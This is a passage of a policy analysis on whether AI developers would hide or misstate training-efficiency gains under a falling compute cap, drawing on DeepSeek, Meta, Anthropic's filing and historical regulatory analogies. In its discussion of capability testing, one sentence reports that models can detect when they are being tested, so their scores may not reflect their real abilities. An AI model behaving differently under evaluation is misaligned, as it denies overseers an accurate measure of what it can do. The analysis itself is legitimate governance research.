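The best-known example of a firm supporting a limit on its own product is DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. DuPont had opposed restrictions since the 1970s, but according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), it broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 by supporting an international limit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut, and in March 1988 DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out.

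*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains the change mainly by profit, though it also credits the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules. CFCs had become a cheap commodity made by too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to produce them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were still available, so the new market depended on government restrictions.

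DuPont's managers said instead that scientific evidence had driven the 1988 decision, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effects during the week they made it. The timing fits their account, since DuPont acted within days of a major scientific report on ozone loss. Falkner replies that the report did not require any particular policy, and that DuPont could have defended the existing limits, as most companies using CFCs did. He sees the decision as a strategic choice to get ahead of further regulation.

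Historians also disagree about whether DuPont already had a substitute when it changed sides. Ted Parson, who wrote a book on the ozone negotiations, says it did not. He argues, in comments reproduced in the blog post *Lost in ozone again* (2011), that the crucial technical advances came after governments had decided on the 50% cut. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. But Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980.

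Both accounts can be largely right, because DuPont could know of a promising chemical without being able to manufacture it on a large scale. According to Falkner, observers in 1988 still did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy found that, until after the Protocol was signed, the company's research spending on substitutes was less than half its average relative to sales. When DuPont backed the limit, it probably had a head start over smaller producers but did not yet have a finished product.

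An AI developer might likewise support a falling cap before it had found any efficiency gains, if it expected to find them faster than its rivals. But DuPont had much less at stake than an AI developer would. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and it hoped to replace them with something more profitable. Supporting regulation also didn't give DuPont control over what followed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Congress taxed windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont planned to sell. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, found other ways to clean circuit boards instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement.

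## What do AI developers advertise about efficiency today, and what do they keep secret?

No developer faces a ratcheted cap today, so what developers disclose now reflects commercial pressure alone. They publish a lot about their models' capabilities and prices, but much less about training compute. The best-known exception is a figure from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek's cheap training run

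In December 2024 DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3, along with its weights, the numerical values that training produces. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company said that the model performed about as well as leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

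DeepSeek stated that this cost left out earlier research and trial runs, which can cost far more than the final run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, but only $2 million of that on the final pre-training run. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3, and its cost table has no entry for training that model. As with DistilBERT, the size of the saving depends on whether the teacher model's compute is counted.

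The figure also doesn't show how much computing power the company had. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that the company owned about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around a billion dollars. He concludes that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

Outsiders can check part of the claim. Anyone who downloads the weights can see that V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP with its own formulas and converts this to about 2.5 million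 chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. The stated hours are therefore plausible for the stated method. But Amodei points out that outsiders can't verify the number of tokens. DeepSeek could have done more training than it reported and presented the result as efficiency.

### How large was the gain?

The size of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency gain depends on the baseline. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better after 30.84 million chip-hours of training on superior chips. V3 used one-eleventh as many chip-hours.

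Amodei compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost a few tens of millions of dollars and which Anthropic trained nine to twelve months before his essay. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and he places V3 behind the American models by roughly another factor of two. A model like V3 should then have cost about eight times less than its American predecessors even without a breakthrough, so by his account DeepSeek was on trend at best. However, Amodei runs a competitor, and he declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, which readers would need to check his argument.

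If a regulator had set a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a full offset for efficiency gains and accepted the comparison with Llama, the elevenfold gain would have lowered the cap to about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek could not then have lawfully repeated its own training run. The regulator would have needed Anthropic's records to use Amodei's comparison instead.

Chip-hours and dollars are also poor measures of the operations (FLOP) that a compute cap limits. Some of DeepSeek's techniques save FLOP, such as activating only part of the model for each token. Others get more FLOP from each chip. A scheduling method called DualPipe reduces idle time by letting chips calculate while they exchange data. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at low precision, which makes each operation faster. These two techniques reduce the hours and the bill but not the number of operations. Unless the regulator gave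 low-precision operations less weight, a developer under a cap could advertise such savings without lowering its own limit.

### How investors and policy analysts reacted

DeepSeek's cost figure became famous about a month after it was published, when the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17%. Amodei called the fall baffling because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models and so buy as many chips as before. The episode shows that investors care about training efficiency, but because the loss fell on a chip supplier, it doesn't show how much they would pay for a developer that was more efficient than its rivals.

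The policy reaction is more relevant to a falling cap, because DeepSeek's compute was already limited by the restrictions the United States had placed on exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. After DeepSeek's success, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for stronger export controls, and noted that a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips the company had from before the restrictions might have contributed to its efficiency gains. Amodei also wanted tighter controls, including a ban on the H20 chip, which Nvidia could still sell to China.

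DeepSeek showed that it could do more with restricted hardware, and influential Americans responded by asking for tighter restrictions. DeepSeek published its figures even though its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money. This is some evidence that a developer will advertise efficiency even when doing so could bring a stricter limit.

The evidence is weak, though, because no rule tied the export controls to DeepSeek's efficiency. The company could also hope that its success would discredit the controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop models from improving. A developer that dislikes a fixed limit may therefore advertise efficiency to make the limit look pointless. This would backfire under a ratcheted cap, because the regulator would respond to the same evidence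 by lowering the limit.

### Figures for part of the work

Other developers have published training figures that cover less than DeepSeek's. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own models, collects several. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported a cost of $0.53 million for its M1 model, based on three weeks' use of 512 H800 chips. That figure covers only reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The guide lists no cost for the earlier continued pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 has 46 billion active parameters, so the rule of thumb gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for that stage, probably several times the compute used for reinforcement learning.

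OpenAI disclosed that its open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train. The guide doesn't give the model's dollar cost or number of training tokens, so we can't use the rule of thumb to check that figure.

Today a developer can look more efficient by counting only its cheapest stage or comparing itself with an inefficient predecessor. Under a ratcheted cap, it could look less efficient, and so keep a higher limit, by counting every experiment and comparing itself with the best available method. Both sets of figures could be accurate. If a regulator based its initial estimates of g on today's announcements, they would probably be too high, and the values it received once the cap took effect would probably be too low.

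### Meta reveals the size but not the method

The clearest training-efficiency claim by a leading closed developer in 2026 came from Meta. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's April announcement of the model, credits nine months of changes to architecture, optimisation and data with raising "the capability we can extract from every unit of compute", which is almost exactly the definition of algorithmic efficiency. Meta says it can now reach the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

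To get this figure, Meta trained a series of small models with the new method, fitted a curve relating their performance to training FLOP, and used the curve to estimate how much compute a given level of performance would require. The gain is therefore partly an extrapolation and could differ in a full-sized run. It also depends on how efficient Maverick was. Meta also says Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but a developer can't easily compare its models with those of rivals that keep their base models and compute figures private.

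Meta advertised the gain but did not explain how to reproduce it. According to *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's move away from open models, the company withheld the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods. Meta had been more open with Llama 4. It released that model's weights, so competitors could at least study the finished model.

Meta's claim discloses the size of an efficiency gain, and a ratcheted cap would penalize that kind of disclosure. If the regulator accepted a tenfold gain over the baseline and lowered the cap to offset it fully, a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would fall to 0.9 × 10^24 for every developer, although Meta's rivals would not have learned the technique. Without a cap, the announcement did Meta little harm, since it gave rivals almost nothing to copy.

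### Cheaper to run

Other closed developers have mostly advertised the cost of running their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. Anthropic attributed both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency, but didn't say how much came from each.

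The company also said it had preserved its profit margins. If it kept the same percentage margin on Opus 5.5, its own cost per task must have fallen by about 40% too. But it could have cut this cost with a smaller model, better chips or shorter answers, without training more efficiently.

Prices can fall for reasons unrelated to technology. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, it charged a fraction of what close rivals did for output (Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30). *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise training and running its models from advertising revenue. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the price as an attack on competitors' high margins. A regulator that treated a low price as evidence of efficient training could mistake a subsidy from advertising for an efficiency gain.

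### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose more about its costs, and it faces legal risk under securities law if it misleads investors. Anthropic began the process of going public on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, has postponed its listing until next year.

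Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. At MIRI's rough price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, that would buy about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. This total covers experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude as well as training, so it isn't an estimate of any one training run. Anthropic does not disclose its mix of chip types or how it divides its compute between training, research and customers.

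The filing includes a measure that resembles efficiency, revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links the increase to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so that its supply of compute did not follow current demand. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in that quarter were 300% higher than a year earlier, while its revenue was 1,368% higher. A developer could raise this ratio just as much by finding more customers for an unchanged model, so it provides no definite information about A.

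Anthropic also advertised its productivity. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the core of the business plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic claims it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. Investors might infer that faster research will produce more efficient training methods. A regulator could suspect the same but couldn't derive g from the coding figures, because they don't measure how useful the resulting methods are.

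### Who rewards each kind of claim

Investors want to know whether the next, larger model will be worth its cost. Meta's announcement addressed this concern by mentioning larger models in development and offering its results as proof that its methods worked as it scaled up. Fortune (2026) repeated the compute claim to business readers, along with Meta's description of Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder". Investors need to know the size of a gain and have some reason to believe the number, but they don't need to understand the technique.

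Customers have little reason to care how many FLOP went into training. They compare models by capability and price, and developers supply them with test results. Twelve of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues scored published evaluations of their models' capabilities. Training efficiency matters to customers only when a developer uses it to offer a better or cheaper model, so a developer could hide an efficiency gain from them and still sell the improved model.

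Researchers who want credit have to disclose their methods, because colleagues can't assess or build on a bare number. DeepSeek claimed to be the first to validate its low-precision training framework on an extremely large model, and described a new way of spreading work evenly across the parts of the model. A developer can't establish that it was first with a technique it keeps secret. The publication also won praise from Amodei, a competitor, who called the innovations genuine and impressive and the engineers very talented.

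Such praise presumably helps with recruitment. A researcher choosing an employer can read DeepSeek's paper and judge the work, but can learn little from Meta's announcement except that its new team has achieved something. Neither case shows how many people joined because of an efficiency claim, so this benefit is inferred from a reasonable guess about what researchers value.

Governments can sometimes reward efficiency and sometimes punish it. A country deciding whether to build its own model may favour a developer that has shown it can train one cheaply, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* presents training costs to countries making that decision. DeepSeek's experience was different because the government restricting its chips regarded China as a rival. A regulator running a ratcheted cap would be unusual because it would respond to efficiency with a fixed penalty, whatever it thought of the developer.

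Advertising an efficiency gain can also prompt a competitor to disclose information. To argue that DeepSeek's achievement was ordinary, Amodei gave an approximate cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, said when it was trained, and denied that Anthropic had used a larger model to help train it. He might have disclosed none of this if DeepSeek had kept quiet. Developers under a cap would have less reason to advertise their gains, so the regulator could lose competitors' responses as well as the original claims.

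### What developers already hide

Amodei calls an efficiency gain a "compute multiplier". He says every leading AI company regularly finds many of them, most often around 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. His definition is slightly broader than g because it also includes techniques that make better use of the hardware.

Eight small efficiency gains of 1.2-fold each multiply to 4.3-fold, slightly more than the fourfold annual improvement that Amodei guesses for the whole field. A company could therefore keep pace with the field without making any single discovery large enough to announce. Amodei doesn't describe Anthropic's gains or say how many it has found. His fourfold figure is a guess with no published data behind it, whereas in 2020 his team published an estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.68-fold a year.

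The secrecy is easier to measure in the transparency index, in which Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each had disclosed about its main model in 2025. Nine indicators cover compute, including the amount used in the final training run. Others cover training data properties and basic model information, such as size and architecture. The table shows the percentage of indicators in each of these three areas that selected companies met.

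| Company and model | Compute | Data properties | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 20% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | 20% | 75% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 100% | 40% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all thirteen | 26% | 15% | 38% |

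Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. DeepSeek got no credit for disclosing compute because the index scored R1, and DeepSeek's well-known compute figure is for V3. OpenAI scored zero on compute for o3, although it published the chip-hours for gpt-oss. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models are thought to use the most compute were the most secretive about it.

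Disclosure has become less common. The average score across all 100 indicators rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, though Wan and colleagues made many of the indicators stricter that year. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had once shared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute as 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5.

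Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about their computing infrastructure because they see it as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. If Epoch AI is right that better data accounts for most of the improvement in efficiency, developers are hiding the main source of that improvement for legal as well as commercial reasons. But IBM received perfect scores in all three areas, so companies can disclose these facts and stay in business. IBM may have less to lose by being open, however, because it is not competing to build the most capable model.

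Developers advertise test results, which show something close to E in the basic equation, but they conceal C. Outsiders therefore can't divide E by C to find A.

### What a falling cap would silence

The leading closed developers already hide their training methods from competitors, so a cap would do little to make those methods more secret from the public. These developers also hide their data and most of their compute figures, and they rarely announce small efficiency gains. Under a cap, the regulator would at least see the compute figures.

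A company that hides a method only from competitors can still describe it to a regulator who promises confidentiality. Some developers have shared more when asked. In 2024, several disclosed their training FLOP for the first time in response to the transparency index. But under a ratcheted cap, telling the regulator about an efficiency gain in confidence would hurt the developer almost as much as making it public, because either would lower the limit. Developers that now hide their gains only from rivals would have a new reason to hide them from the regulator too.

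Public statements about the size of training gains are the most likely to disappear. Meta's tenfold claim is the clearest example, followed by DeepSeek publishing its training hours beside its test results. Executives might also stop offering rough guesses if these could influence the cap. Researchers have used one such guess, Amodei's fourfold a year, as one of their few estimates from inside a leading company.

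A compute cap could also discourage developers from publishing their methods, because doing so reveals the size of the efficiency gain. DeepSeek has been among the most open of the major developers about its methods despite competition, but a cap could lead it to stop publishing them. Researchers elsewhere would then lose access to techniques they can now copy. This would slow the spread of efficiency gains, which might suit a regulator trying to limit capability.

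Under a cap, developers could keep advertising their test results, falling prices and better use of chips, since none of these reveals training efficiency by itself. Anthropic already relies mainly on such claims, so it would have to change its advertising less than Meta or DeepSeek would. But test results would reveal more than they do now, because the regulator would know how much compute the developer had used to achieve them.

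## Can a developer sell a better model and still hide how efficiently it was trained?

Anyone who can use a model, including a regulator, can measure how good it is. Effective compute (E) is efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (C), so a regulator that has verified C and estimated E from tests can divide E by C to estimate A. A developer that sells its best model therefore reveals much of what it wants to hide about its efficiency. But the estimate is rough, and small efficiency gains can stay hidden within its margin of error for some time.

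### Working out efficiency from a released model

Suppose inspectors verify that a developer used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, and tests show that it performs as well as older models that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the baseline method, an efficiency gain of about 3. If the capability match could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the baseline method might have needed anything from 4.5 to 18 × 10^24 FLOP, so the gain lies between 1.5 and 6. If the regulator lowered the cap to fully offset the gain, a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would fall to between 1.5 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator could be confident that the developer had made a gain but wouldn't know how far to lower the cap.

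Converting test scores into compute is the difficult step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results from 38 tests into a single capability scale, then measures how fast capability rises with compute among models that share a training recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65 on this scale, and its predecessor o3 scores 2.51. At the average slope for three generations of Meta's Llama models, doubling the compute adds only about 0.12, which is less than the gap between GPT-5 and o3. A regulator would therefore have to place a model on the scale very precisely to estimate its training compute within a factor of two.

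The slope is also uncertain. If a model scores 0.3 higher than the baseline method would with the same compute, the implied gain is about 4.5-fold using the slope for Llama 2 and about 12-fold using the slope for Llama 3.1.

Models also vary in efficiency for reasons that nobody has identified. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of capability. After adjusting for training compute, release date and developer, it found that among the main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile still got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. The difference was 186-fold on a mathematics test, so the estimate depends heavily on which test is used.

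A regulator should be able to estimate training efficiency better than Mertens and colleagues could. They had to use outside estimates of compute for many large closed models, and their formula counts only a model's own training, so help from a larger teacher model looks like efficiency. They also left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use when answering questions. A regulator could use verified compute figures, many tests and a series of models from each developer, and could ask for the developer's own estimates. Heim and Koessler note that companies can use effective compute internally to decide when a model needs safety checks, because they have the tools and information to measure it.

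### When the regulator sees only half the equation

What the regulator can conclude depends on whether it has verified the compute and tested the capability.

| Compute verified? | Capability tested? | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The efficiency gain, within the error of the tests: about 3 in the example, and between 1.5 and 6 |
| Yes | No | Whether the run was within the cap, but nothing definite about efficiency |
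| No | Yes | Only A × C: a result worth 9 × 10^24 could come from a threefold gain and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or from the baseline method and 9 × 10^24 |
| No | No | Only what the developer chooses to report |

Outsiders today can usually test a model but cannot verify how much compute was used to train it. Under a cap, a regulator could still infer something about efficiency from the test results. If the cap were 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a model performed as well as one trained with 27 × 10^24 FLOP using the baseline method, its developer must have either improved efficiency at least threefold or broken the cap.

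*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could verify what a data centre's chips were used for. The data centre would keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would re-run some of the declared work to check the register, then confirm that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a prohibited training run. The re-runs would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, and a developer might split a hidden run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart were mainly considering governments trying to evade a treaty. A company supervised by its own government would have fewer ways to hide chips.

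Inspectors who test a model's capability must be sure that they have the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the model is identical to the one the developer trained or deployed. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

### Gains too small to notice

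Suppose a developer's training methods become three times as efficient each year, and it regularly sells models that use them but reports no gains. If the regulator's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two either way, an estimated gain of less than twofold could be an error. The regulator can be sure of noticing the gain only once it passes fourfold, after about 15 months, because even an estimate of half the true value will then exceed twofold. The regulator might notice sooner, but the developer could hope to hide the gain for up to 15 months without withholding anything from customers.

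If the estimates varied as much as the models in Mertens and colleagues' data, which span a 41-fold range, the same calculation would give about three years and five months. Better testing would therefore weaken the incentive to hide gains, even if penalties stayed the same.

### Explaining a gain away

Once a gain is too large to pass as an error, the developer could admit that the model is better but give another reason for it. It could credit better data, more work after the main training run, or more computation before the model answers.

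All of these are plausible. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better data and optimisation, and notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which is more than twenty times its size. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Such improvements could therefore easily account for a threefold gain.

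Crediting a gain to data helps the developer only under some rules. If the regulator counts every improvement in capability per FLOP as efficiency, the source of the gain makes no difference. If it counts only new algorithms, developers will credit as much as they can to data, and the regulator will struggle to prove them wrong. That explanation could still be awkward for a developer, because the regulator may ask to see the data and copyright owners may ask where it came from.

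A model can score higher by using more computation per answer, even if its training hasn't improved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rough estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can replace a tenfold increase in computation per answer. If the exchange works equally well in the other direction, a developer could explain an apparent threefold gain in training efficiency by claiming that its new model uses 1.7 to 3 times as much computation per answer. The regulator could check this claim by testing the old and new models with the same amount of computation per answer.

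### Keeping the better model in-house

A developer can avoid these questions by not releasing the model. The regulator would still know how much compute went into it, but wouldn't know how capable the model was unless it could demand a test.

Delaying a release loses the developer sales, but it also keeps the cap high for the next model. In the earlier example, the developer's methods improve threefold each year under a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a full offset. If it releases its first improved model, the cap falls to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the next year's model has 27 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, the same as the first. If it keeps the first model secret, the next one has 81 × 10^24 FLOP.

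Suppose, for illustration, that each tripling of effective compute adds $6 billion a year to sales. Releasing the first model brings in an extra $6 billion a year. Waiting a year brings in nothing extra at first, then $12 billion a year. Ignoring discounting, a developer that waits breaks even at the end of the second year and comes out ahead after that. But if a rival reveals the same efficiency gain during the first year, the cap falls anyway and the developer has lost sales without any benefit.

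Secrecy becomes more attractive if the model is also valuable inside the company. A developer can use a model internally whether or not it releases it, so internal use alone is no reason to delay, but it reduces the share of the model's value that the developer gives up by waiting. Suppose each tripling is also worth $10 billion a year in faster research. A developer that releases its first model gets $16 billion a year. One that releases nothing gets $10 billion in the first year but $20 billion in the second, when its secret model is two triplings ahead. In this example, if a model is worth more in research than in sales, secrecy pays better from the second year even if the developer never sells the better model.

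AI research is the most likely use to reach that point, because a model that helps find more efficient training methods also improves its successors. Scher (2026) says in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that leading companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, and expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic already puts about two-thirds of its compute and infrastructure spending into training, research and internal use. That shows how much the company invests in research, but not how much a withheld model would speed up that research.

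Most developers probably couldn't delay releasing a better model for long today, because they need new models to keep customers and persuade investors, and humans still do much of the research. Delay becomes easier as models take over that research, provided the company has patient investors or enough income from older products. If developers did delay releases, a regulator that tested only released models would miss the most capable ones.

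### Efficiency that does not exist

So far, the developer has reported its compute honestly. If it can hide compute, it may instead overstate its efficiency. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP but reports 3 × 10^24. Its model performs as well as the baseline method should with 9 × 10^24, so the regulator infers a threefold gain that doesn't exist. If the regulator fully offsets that gain, it lowers the cap from 9 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and honest developers using the baseline method lose two-thirds of their effective compute.

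The developer would also face the lower cap, so it gains an advantage over its rivals only if it can keep hiding compute. Concealing a violation may be a more pressing motive. If the developer uses 27 × 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 9 × 10^24, its model will look too good for the cap, and an efficiency gain is the obvious innocent explanation.

The regulator can ask the developer to demonstrate the method. If inspectors use it themselves and find that it saves no compute, unreported compute becomes the likelier explanation. The check is less reliable when a gain appears only at large scale, because a small trial could show no saving even if the developer is honest.

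The argument over DeepSeek's cheap training run shows how hard it is for outsiders to determine how efficiently a model was trained. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI defends the company's figures and considers the reported chip-hours, if anything, high for a model with that design.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800 chips and 10,000 of the more powerful H100s, and spent a total of about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek shared the chips with the investment firm High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. These estimates cover the whole company, while Epoch AI's covers one training run, so both can be right. The extra chips would have made unreported training possible, but they are not evidence that it happened.

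In February 2026, a senior American official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official did not say how the government knew, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found numerical patterns matching Blackwell chips in the published weights of six models. DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released these models since April, and the companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation. The patterns show which chips created the weights, but do not prove that the same chips did the training. They also do not show how many FLOP the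 developer used, which a regulator would need to know to expose a false efficiency claim.

### Testing for unexplained gains

Scher proposes having independent evaluators test AI models for unexplained capability gains. He has in mind the MIRI draft agreement, which restricts both compute and research. Capability should hardly improve under those restrictions, so a marked improvement would suggest that someone had broken one of them. He thinks the tests would be most useful where inspectors can see little of the development process, for instance because governments lack the political will to allow closer monitoring.

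Under a ratcheted cap that left research legal, the regulator would expect some improvement. It would have to compare the capability it measured with what the developer's reports implied:

unexplained gain = measured E ÷ (reported A × verified C)

If a developer reports a twofold gain and uses 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the regulator should expect 9 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. If the true gain is threefold, effective compute would be 13.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1.5 times the expected figure and well within a twofold error. If the developer understated its progress by this much every year, the regulator could not be sure of noticing for almost three and a half years, compared with 15 months if the developer reported nothing.

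Scher concludes that such evaluations could justify an investigation but could not prove a violation, and he ranks them eleventh in priority among twelve measures for monitoring declared organisations. Evaluators need access to the model, so they can't test one built in complete secrecy, though governments could require access before release. Researchers also can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from the compute, data and methods used to build it, which makes it hard to say when a gain is unexplained. And models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their scores may not reflect what they can do.

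False alarms would be common if regulators relied on public test results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulations to test a method that could usually detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The simulated changes were across the whole field, and a single developer's hidden gain would leave fewer data points.

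Inspectors could look for the method instead. Scher suggests that developers submit the code for training runs on monitored chips so that automated reviewers can check it for new techniques. He cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop, so a company could do much of the research unnoticed. But a large training run that used the results would normally require monitored chips, and reviewers could find the new technique in the submitted code. They would still have to test it against the baseline to learn how much compute it saved.

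## What did firms do when regulators or managers tightened targets elsewhere?

Television makers, carmakers, factory workers and company managers have worked under targets that could become stricter when they did well. Some held back better products, some misreported their results, and some did neither. None of these targets limited computation, so each case is only a partial analogy for a ratcheted compute cap.

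### Televisions that set their own standard

The closest match is Japan's Top Runner Program, which began regulating the energy efficiency of televisions in 1998. *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano, 2016) describes how the regulator groups televisions by screen size and other features, then finds the most efficient one on sale in each group in a base year. Every television in that group sold in a later target year must be at least that efficient.

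A manufacturer with an efficient new design knows that selling it in the base year could tighten the rule. Firms elsewhere can rarely predict the effect of their sales so well. The US Department of Energy typically takes three years to set an appliance standard and may revise its proposal several times.

According to Amano, the manufacturer may want to hold the design back because a looser standard lets it sell a wider range of sets later, including less efficient ones, and so avoid competing directly with its rivals. But it may also want to release the design, because doing so may raise its rivals' costs more than its own.

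To find out when each reason prevails, Amano used market data to estimate what buyers wanted and what it cost firms to offer efficient sets. The estimates helped distinguish firms that held back to influence the standard from firms that found efficiency too expensive. In the simulations, firms were more likely to hold back when they had few competitors or when their costs were similar. Holding back was harder to sustain with many competitors, especially if one firm had a cost advantage and was willing to release its best set. A later version of the paper, Amano and Ohashi (2018), describes the same two incentives.

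The results fit Puller's model, in which only a firm well ahead of its rival wants a tighter standard, and add to it by using costs and demand from a real market. Amano could see which televisions the firms sold and when, but had to infer their motives from a model.

Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015) modeled the same rule with two firms and two periods. Both firms sell less efficient products in the first period, before the standard takes effect, and more efficient ones afterwards. Total energy consumption over both periods is the same as it would have been without the rule. This exact cancellation probably depends on the model's assumptions, but Amano similarly warns about real data that if firms hold back before a standard is set, comparing products before and after will make the standard look more effective than it was.

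*Japan's Top Runner Programme*, a policy summary, gives a more favourable account. It reports that manufacturers strongly support the scheme and regard efficiency as a competitive advantage. It also reports that they have always met or exceeded their targets, so the government has never had to take enforcement action. Firms may have been eager to improve, or they may have kept the targets easy, particularly since, according to the summary, they are directly involved in setting them.

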